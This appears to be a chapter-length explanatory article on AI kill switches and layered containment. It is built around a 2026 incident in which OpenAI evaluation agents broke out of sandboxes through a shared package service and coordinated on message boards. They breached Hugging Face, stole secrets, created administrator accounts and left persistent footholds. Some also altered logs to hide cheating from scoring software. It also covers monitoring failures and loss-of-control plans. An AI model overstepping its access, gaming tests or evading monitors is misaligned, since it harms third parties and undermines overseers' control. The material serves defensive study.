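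Even the shortest delay, between the alert on 19 July and the first stopped runs, gave agents time to read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, take full control of one of the underlying machines and create a new administrator account. Some of the secrets were credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent used these credentials, but an intruder who did might have been able to interfere with the next alert.

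### Who ended the intrusion

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, removed their footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials, all without knowing whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company still didn't know which model was behind the attack. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

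Hugging Face handled the intrusion with ordinary incident response, done quickly and with AI on the defending side as well. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. The company tried to analyse the attackers' commands with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

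It is less clear how long Hugging Face took to notice. The company's disclosure, published on a Thursday, dated the detection to "earlier this week", but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. The last logged activity was on Monday 13 July, so the two accounts don't quite fit. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path, and stayed for about two and a half days.

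Hugging Face may also have been lucky. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and that the attack wound down afterwards. They don't know why the runs ended. If the runs reached a time limit, the defenders did not cause part of the decline. That would also be slight evidence that switching agents off works, since the attack slowed when fewer agents were running.

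Some agents carried on elsewhere. From 13 to 19 July they turned to OpenAI's own research network, where Hugging Face's repairs made no difference.

### Detection in time

Before the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI had three warnings, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Different people dealt with them, and what the first group knew did not reach the last. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July outage were unaware of the message board and of how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

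The 27 June responders did know about the message board, so their mistake was a different one. The alert was set off by an agent scanning a network for openings. That would be alarming from a program that sorts invoices, but it looks almost normal in a test where agents are told to hack. This is a guess at the reason for the advice to continue, which OpenAI doesn't explain. Volt Typhoon's victims had the same difficulty recognising intruders who used the administrators' own tools.

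OpenAI had better monitoring than it used on these evaluations. It already monitored many training runs, and most of its staff's coding agents, with software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says that the version it uses now would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the claim with hindsight, after tuning its monitors to recognise this sort of behaviour. An alert would have helped only if the security team had then stopped the run, and the staff on call on 27 June chose not to stop it.

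All three of OpenAI's alerts in June and July came at a weekend, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. This may be chance, but one improvement Hugging Face made afterwards was to ensure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

### Completeness

On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised service down, and the cyber evaluations paused until 7 July. The pause stopped the agents from acting in those evaluations, but the problem returned because OpenAI restarted the evaluations before it had removed everything that made the first escape possible.

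Responders took away the shared password that agents had been using and blocked the flaw that had given them administrator rights. But responders didn't know about a second flaw in the same service, which agents found within about a day of the restart.

The research model behind most of the incident had been in training while agents could use the message board and the internet connection. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and using unofficial channels, which probably made these tactics more likely in the evaluations. Rebuilding a server and deleting every file an intruder left there doesn't remove a habit learned in training, because the habit is stored in the model's weights and is still present the next time the model runs.

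The incident also involved conventional persistence. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used them to forge a new administrator login. The later agents didn't need anyone to sneak them back in, or a hidden program to survive from the earlier attack.

In the final clean-up, OpenAI at first missed a running model, even though it was searching its own computers for its own models with help from outside experts. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job involving that family of research models had been shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI found one more saved version still running, with little traffic, and shut that down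 too.

### Reach

OpenAI met this condition for the agents themselves, since they all ran on computers it controlled, but the agents had also used systems outside its control. Agents had taken over a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. They had also stored data and attack files in somebody's account at another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Stopping the agents would leave both footholds in place until someone with access cleaned them up.

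Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own servers, but it couldn't end the runs at OpenAI that were driving them, and until 20 July it didn't know whom to ask to stop them.

It took longer to identify who owned the agents than to expel them. Five days passed between Hugging Face's public disclosure and OpenAI's, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Both companies had clues. When they compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that it had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

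### Willingness to act

The clearest case of unwillingness to order a shutdown came on 27 June, and the disruption it would have caused is a poor explanation. OpenAI would have had to interrupt an internal test that no customer was using, whereas Colonial Pipeline had to weigh a shutdown against the fuel supply of the East Coast.

Suppose that stopping the run would have wasted $100,000 of computing and staff time, and that an intrusion into another company costs everyone involved $20 million in total. By the rule from the earlier section, stopping was worthwhile if the chance of such an intrusion was above 0.5 per cent. Anyone who took the possibility seriously would probably have put the chance higher. The responders may never have considered it, because no agent had yet hacked another company on its own initiative. If so, they failed to stop the run because they underestimated the danger,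 rather than because they were unwilling to waste the money.

OpenAI also stood to gain from finishing its tests, while Hugging Face bore much of the damage when they went wrong. OpenAI has published nothing that shows this difference in incentives influenced the decision on 27 June or the restart on 7 July.

By late July the company was far more willing to stop. It paused part of the training of its latest models and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, at what it calls significant cost. These stops were much more expensive than the one it had declined in June.

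### Sufficiency

Whether stopping the agents would have ended the harm depends on the date. The table assumes that OpenAI stopped all the runs and kept them stopped.

| Date of the stop | Harm already done |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Compromised package service inside OpenAI, and unauthorised use of some Hugging Face accounts in May |
| 10 July | The same, plus a hijacked program belonging to Modal's customer |
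| 13 July | The same, plus private data, code and credentials taken from Hugging Face |
| 19 July, the actual date | The same, plus administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster |

Stopping the agents on 27 June would have been almost enough. By 13 July it could no longer protect Hugging Face, which would still have had to replace its credentials, check its code and rebuild its servers. Agents had also installed a program on those servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Once the agents were stopped, the program would have received no new instructions, but it would have stayed on the servers until somebody removed it.

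### No sign of self-copying

OpenAI started all the agents, so their large number is not evidence that they spread like a worm. According to Wijk and colleagues, the company launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, and some of them found the message board. The technical report, which lists the key events to the minute, does not mention any weights leaving the company. The agents sent commands, files and stolen data across the internet while the models stayed on OpenAI's hardware.

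Hugging Face described the attackers' control system as "self-migrating", meaning that it moved between public services. That system passed on orders and results but could not have run a model, so the incident is not evidence that a leading model can copy itself. The case for that possibility still rests on the laboratory experiments with open-weight models. Information did spread between agents, however. When one agent discovered a password or a flaw, the discovery became available to hundreds of others, including agents that started days later, so ending the first agent's run would not have stopped the others from using it.

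### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

The harm was much smaller than in the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes as the most severe case of its kind that the company has found. But Hugging Face learned who had attacked it nine days after the first data left its servers, whereas Australia waited at least two months to find out. It is unclear from the dates alone how much of that time OpenAI was unaware of the breach and how much it spent deciding what to say.

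Like Hugging Face, Australia had no control over the agent or the computers it ran on. But Hugging Face detected its intruders and could respond before anyone notified it. A government that learns of a breach months later can repair the portal and change the passwords, but the run it would need to stop has probably already ended.

### A failure of monitoring and judgement

A defender of the kill switch can fairly reply that the switch worked and people should have used it sooner. OpenAI owned the hardware and had the authority to stop the runs, and its staff were looking at the relevant run on 27 June. When the company finally acted, it stopped the runs and blocked the evaluation within about a day. The technical report describes no agent trying to prevent its own shutdown.

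Marius Horatau, a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) that the incident was a major operational security failure and had little to do with AI capability. OpenAI kept the agents apart but gave them all access to one shared service connected to the network, which he regards as a classic design mistake.

For several weeks, OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion with a single instruction, so the incident does not support the idea that a dangerous AI is beyond its developer's control as soon as it misbehaves. The circumstances were also unusual because OpenAI had removed protections that its customers' agents normally have. In later tests, OpenAI found that its standard instructions and software for ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

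But monitoring and judgement correspond to two of the five conditions, detection and willingness, so a failure of either is a failure of the kill switch as a defence. OpenAI's switch was close to ideal. The company controlled the machines, needed nobody's permission and had no customers who would be affected by a shutdown, yet the agents still had 22 days after the first decision to let them continue. A hospital or a foreign government would have found it harder to stop them.

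The agents were not especially difficult opponents either. They were trying to pass a test, and many already had the answer OpenAI's scoring software checked for. Some tried to hide their cheating from that software, but OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Warnings were still missed, and an AI that was hiding from people would have left fewer of them.

One incident, studied because it went badly, can't show how often switches fail, but it makes it hard to argue that owning the hardware is enough. Horatau's criticism is about what happened before anyone needed a switch. He points out that designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that something will eventually break out, so they add more barriers and monitoring to limit how far it can get.

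## Containment that does not depend on one switch

Designers who assume that an agent will sometimes break out of its sandbox can limit the harm it does if shutdown is late or incomplete. They can use each of the five conditions for a working kill switch to decide which safeguards to add.

| How the switch may fail | What limits the harm |
|---|---|
| Nobody notices in time | Logs the agent cannot alter, and automatic isolation of single machines |
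| Some copies keep running | Segmentation, outbound traffic blocked by default, protected weights |
| The system runs on somebody else's hardware | Agreements with cloud companies, network operators and other states |
| Nobody wants to order a stop | Small, reversible stops that staff can use without asking |
| The harm outlasts the stop | New credentials, eradication, and checks before restart |

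Most of these are ordinary security practice, and the NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues recommends many of them to any organisation.

### Limiting where an agent can go

Segmentation can limit an invoice-sorting agent's access to the invoice database. If the agent misbehaves, it has few machines to attack, and defenders know roughly where to look for anything it left behind. In the worm model, segmentation reduces N, the number of machines within reach.

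On older office networks, a program that got past the outer firewall could often use many services without further checks. In a zero-trust architecture, each service checks who is making a request and whether they are allowed to make it, even when the request comes from inside the network, so a stolen password is less useful. Nelson and colleagues suggest using zero-trust designs to maintain a map of which systems normally communicate, which makes an unexpected connection easier to spot.

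Blocking outbound traffic by default limits a program to approved destinations. This makes it harder for an agent to send out stolen data, download attack tools or receive orders. But anyone who approves a destination also has to consider what that destination can reach, because OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through the package service.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes and required their workloads to run in separate virtual machines. High-risk workloads now sit behind two network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. OpenAI also added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. On 19 July, agents had done something similar by creating connections that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

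Restrictions can also give agents a reason to look for a way out. On 8 May, an agent tried to break into the package service because it needed online files to complete a spreadsheet and its sandbox couldn't reach them. In the later hacking tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The network restrictions were still sensible, but OpenAI could have removed impossible tasks and trained agents to report missing files, which would have given them less reason to get around the restrictions.

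### Protecting the weights

If nobody can take a model's weights out of the building, the developer's own switch can stop every copy. In 2024, RAND published a study of how to protect weights. It identifies 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The first level can keep out only amateurs, the third deals with criminal groups and disloyal employees, and the fifth is for a developer that a government has made a priority target.

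One basic measure is to keep fewer copies of a model's weights. RAND's security guidance recommends storing weights on secure servers, away from local devices and outside connections. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. After its incident, OpenAI moved the affected models to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

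Large models are harder to steal because their files take longer to copy. If a data centre allowed only 1 GB of outbound data a day from the machines that hold the weights, copying out a 400 GB model would take 400 days. Even an intruder who stayed hidden for months would probably not finish. The same limit would delay the theft of a 4.5 GB model by less than five days, and it wouldn't stop an employee with a portable drive.

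Weight protection does nothing about models that are already public, and it does not protect the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND points out in a follow-up report that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people, which makes it much harder to contain than a file.

### Independent logs and automatic isolation

An agent that controls its own records can hide what it did. The usual remedy is to send each record immediately to a separate server where the agent cannot change or delete it. Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly transferring logs to a small number of such servers and monitoring the security tools themselves for signs of tampering.

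OpenAI's incident provides some evidence that this works. Agents tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the scoring software, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. A successful attempt would have been harder to observe. The agents also obtained credentials for some of the company's security sensors, so operators should keep the credentials for their logs out of agents' reach.

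Automatic isolation shortens the time between an alert and a response. The NIST guide suggests letting security software quarantine malicious files, move a compromised computer to an isolated network, or halt an infected container (a packaged program that runs separately from others). It also recommends that staff be able to take these steps by hand.

Isolation can be automatic because it disrupts little. The detector in the earlier false-alarm example flagged 10,098 sessions in a million, nearly all of them innocent. If each alert paused one session for ten minutes, the pauses would add up to about 1,700 hours, an average of about six seconds across the million sessions.

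OpenAI is also adding tripwires based on deception. A common example is a fake password stored where an intruder might look. No legitimate job needs it, so an attempt to use it is a much stronger warning than most unusual behaviour.

### Agreements made before they are needed

A company may need help from businesses that control machines it can't reach. Nelson and colleagues suggest authorising internet and cloud providers in advance to contain certain incidents automatically, such as large floods of hostile traffic. A similar contract for AI agents could state which machines the provider may pause, what evidence it needs and what it must preserve. The Conficker defenders needed almost twelve weeks to set up their partnership, partly because they had to find the right people while the worm was spreading.

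Providers can also make it harder for an escaped AI to obtain machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online freelance marketplaces. These checks would not stop an agent that broke into other people's computers.

Preparations between governments are at an earlier stage. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025 and officially groups AI security incidents with natural disasters.

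CNAS (2025) argues that the US government needs to be able to contain serious AI incidents, and that the White House's AI Action Plan does not specify who would have the authority to act. Chatham House, a think tank in London, proposes protocols that international organisations could activate without waiting for a treaty. It suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to shocks caused by AI. Such protocols would save time only when governments want to cooperate.

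### Small stops that need no meeting

OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This rule would probably have led to a pause on 27 June, because the alert that day was genuine. But the rule applies to alerts from software that reads models' reasoning, and the June alert came from a separate security tool. The word "expected" also gives a manager who wants the results some room to avoid pausing.

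OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. In that time, a program whose copies doubled every 54 minutes, as the Palisade chain's did, would slightly more than double in number, while one as fast as Slammer would have finished spreading. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

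Staff will find it easier to order a stop that has a time limit. The NIST guide suggests deciding in advance how long a containment measure should last, from a few hours to permanently. When the time runs out, somebody should have to decide whether to extend the stop, because an automatic restart could let the same problem recur.

Broader shutdowns need clearer rules about who can order them. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. OpenAI plans to settle similar questions internally, including who can approve a restart.

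### Cleaning up before restarting

Eradication should include replacing every credential the agent could have read, even if the logs don't show that it used them. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them, then checking the restored systems and fixing the root causes before returning the systems to service.

OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows why the last check matters, since a second flaw in the package service was still open. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. It has been more cautious since then, and now approves restarts one workload at a time, with network restrictions and extra monitoring.

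### An incident from first alert to restart

Suppose an insurance company uses 40 AI agents to process claims. The agents run on rented cloud machines and call a model on its developer's servers. At 02:10 one morning, the company's document converter breaks down, and an agent tries to upload a customer's file to a public conversion website. The firewall blocks the connection, and the log server raises an alert.

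At 02:11 an automatic rule pauses the agent, saves its work and isolates its machine. This rule is a small kill switch, and using it delays one claim.

By 02:25 the on-call engineer has read the logs. Before the attempted upload, the agent found an administrator's password in a shared folder and used it to log in to the file service. Six other agents have opened the same folder. At 02:40 she still can't rule out a wider problem, so she uses the kill switch as most people imagine it and pauses all 40 agents. She doesn't need to wake a director first, because the company has decided that claims can wait until the morning, when staff can process the urgent ones by hand.

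At 03:05 the engineer discovers that the pause missed an extra machine. The agent had used the password to start it in the company's cloud account, and it is still running. Under an existing agreement, the cloud provider copies the machine's memory and disk as evidence and shuts it down at 03:20.

Cleanup takes three days. Staff replace every credential that the administrator's account could read, delete two accounts that nobody recognises and rebuild the file service from a checked backup. They also remove the agents' access to the shared folder.

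On Friday the company restarts five agents in a safe mode that lets them read old claims but not make payments or contact other services. Staff break the converter on purpose, and one agent starts searching for passwords again. The new passwords have not changed how the model behaves. The company reports the behaviour to the developer, changes the agents' software so that they stop and ask for help when a tool fails, and repeats the test over the weekend. On Monday a manager who isn't responsible for the claims backlog approves a restart with ten agents, and the rest follow a week later.

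The engineer used the main switch in about a minute, but the company needed six days before it could trust a restart. The example favours the defenders, because the first alert was clear and the extra machine was in the company's own account. If the agent had used a website on the approved list, the first warning might have been the administrator's login, or a customer's complaint weeks later.

### The arithmetic of layers

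If three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from one cause that defeats all of them. That cause occurs 2 per cent of the time, and each safeguard also fails by itself 8 per cent of the time. The chance that all three fail is about

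0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205

or 2 per cent, about 20 times as high.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if failures are unrelated | All fail, if a fifth share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

Adding more safeguards can't bring the last column below 2 per cent. Reducing the shared failures from a fifth to a tenth would lower the figure for three safeguards to about 1.1 per cent.

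OpenAI's package service was a common cause of this kind. It supplied software, gave agents a route to the internet, hosted their message board and stored the key material that later agents found. OpenAI now says that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. It also recommends having AI agents continually attack the company's own defences, because several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap.

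These figures cover a single attempt, but agents can try many times. About 1,200 agents used the second message board. If each made one attempt with a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70 per cent.

Stopping the agents after a failed attempt changes this a great deal. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt leads staff to stop every agent. Even if the agents could otherwise keep trying forever, their chance of ever succeeding would be

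s / (s + (1 − s)d)

Suppose agents keep trying to get past the barriers until they succeed or staff shut them down. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success and each failure has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a shutdown, the agents' overall chance of success is about 2 per cent. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success instead, the overall chance is 29 per cent. If staff ignore every warning, the agents eventually succeed. A kill switch is therefore more useful behind good barriers, because the barriers produce failed attempts that staff can notice and the switch prevents further ones.

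### Plans for larger emergencies

The insurance company could handle its incident with one provider's help. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. It builds on a classification in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) and proposes different responses to accidents and adversaries.

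Trading agents might cause an accident by reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic stops that are easy to reset, like those that halt stock markets during a crash. They work because the problem ends once the systems stop interacting. If a breaker fails, he wants it to disconnect the system, which is safer but lets a faulty breaker interrupt legitimate work.

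Gruetzemacher recommends increasingly severe measures against an adversarial AI, which is one that actively resists attempts to control it. Officials would authorise these measures deliberately and keep them in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. He divides both kinds of response into three classes.

| Class | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: disrupts one data centre at most | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human approval of some steps | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools built to counter the threat |
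| 1: restricts important infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international action |
| 2: shuts down infrastructure widely | Coordinated shutdowns in many countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

In both cases, responders must remove the threat before they relax containment, or the threat will return. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on household devices, where a small program monitors the news and reassembles the model once the emergency measures end. Nobody has demonstrated anything like this, although OpenAI's agents reused key material that earlier agents had left behind. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a safe mode designed for such incidents.

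The framework depends on distinguishing accidents from adversaries, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how. OpenAI's agents fit neither category well, since they broke through barriers deliberately but only to pass a test. A circuit breaker with a quick reset would have been the wrong response, as the July restart showed. When responders can't tell which they are facing and a longer stop would do little harm, they should probably assume an adversary.

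His suggested threshold for severe measures could also delay them too long when a threat is still growing. He would use a class of containment once the incident has done about as much damage as the containment would do, but the decision should depend on the losses a stop can still prevent.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider compulsory incident reporting and track computing resources. It also warns that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, especially if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. A year later, OpenAI was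 still developing severity thresholds for misbehaving models.

### What people have tested

The measures for a single organisation have a much longer record than those for a national or global emergency.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Segmentation, outbound blocking, separate logs | In wide use; outbound blocking failed at OpenAI because of a shared service |
| Automatic isolation | In wide use; at Maersk it contained one later infection |
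| Advance agreements with providers | In use against traffic floods; no public case involving an escaped AI agent |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | In place; no published results |
| OpenAI's tools for halting evaluations across the company | In development |
| Protection of weights against the most capable governments | A first version of a standard |
| Safe-mode restart for AI data centres | Proposed |
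| Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Proposed |

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates how ready the technology is for some of the larger measures. Data-centre-level controls rate "high", meaning that no technical obstacle remains. Weight security rates "medium" because it still needs significant work, and controls built into chips rate "low". A high rating doesn't mean that anyone has used the measure in an emergency. According to the paper, shutting down an AI that has spread across personal computers may not be technically feasible.

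The role-playing exercises that RAND ran with current and former officials tested how people might decide, but nobody had to disconnect a real network.

### The cost of layers

Layers of containment cost money and slow people down. Researchers want agents to browse the web and install software, and OpenAI had left some of these routes open because it needed them for its work. A developer with strict controls may also fall behind a competitor without them.

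Each extra safeguard prevents much less loss than the one before. Suppose a successful break-out would cost 200 million and the safeguards share a fifth of their failures, as in the table above. For each serious attempt, a second safeguard prevents an average loss of about 15 million, a third about 1.2 million and a fourth only about 90,000. With three safeguards in place, halving their shared failures would prevent about 2 million. A company with a limited budget should therefore build a few dissimilar safeguards and look for what they have in common before it buys a fourth.

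An AI developer can also reserve the strictest controls for the most dangerous work. OpenAI plans a basic level of protection for all its research and additional safeguards for higher-risk workloads. An agent that drafts advertisements needs much less containment than one learning to break into computers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers protection against the most capable governments, says that standards have to take productivity into account because researchers tend to work around rules that make their jobs impossible.

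Separation makes up for some of its drawbacks when something goes wrong. The insurance company could pause one agent on weak evidence because the agent's work was separate from everyone else's. Without that separation, the engineer would have had to choose between shutting down the whole claims system and waiting.

### A far more capable system

A much more capable AI might defeat every layer. If each of three safeguards failed 90 per cent of the time against it, all three would fail together about 73 per cent of the time, even if their failures were independent. The AI might also find common causes of failure that the safeguards' designers had missed, or persuade an employee to let it out.

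Gruetzemacher proposes relying on physical and mathematical limits that intelligence can't overcome. For example, even a very intelligent program can't send data through a cable that doesn't exist. He suggests that robots should need regular cryptographic permission to keep working, enforced by hardware that software can't override, and that people should be able to shut down large power plants by hand. But people still install the cables, hold the cryptographic keys and decide when to use them, so these measures would reduce the ways to attack but not remove them all.

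Nobody has tested layered containment against a system like that, and success against today's agents would be weak evidence that it would hold. Against less capable systems, layers can still prevent serious harm and warn people in time to act. If a new model repeatedly gets through barriers that its testers believed were independent, its developer has good reason to stop running it before adding another barrier.
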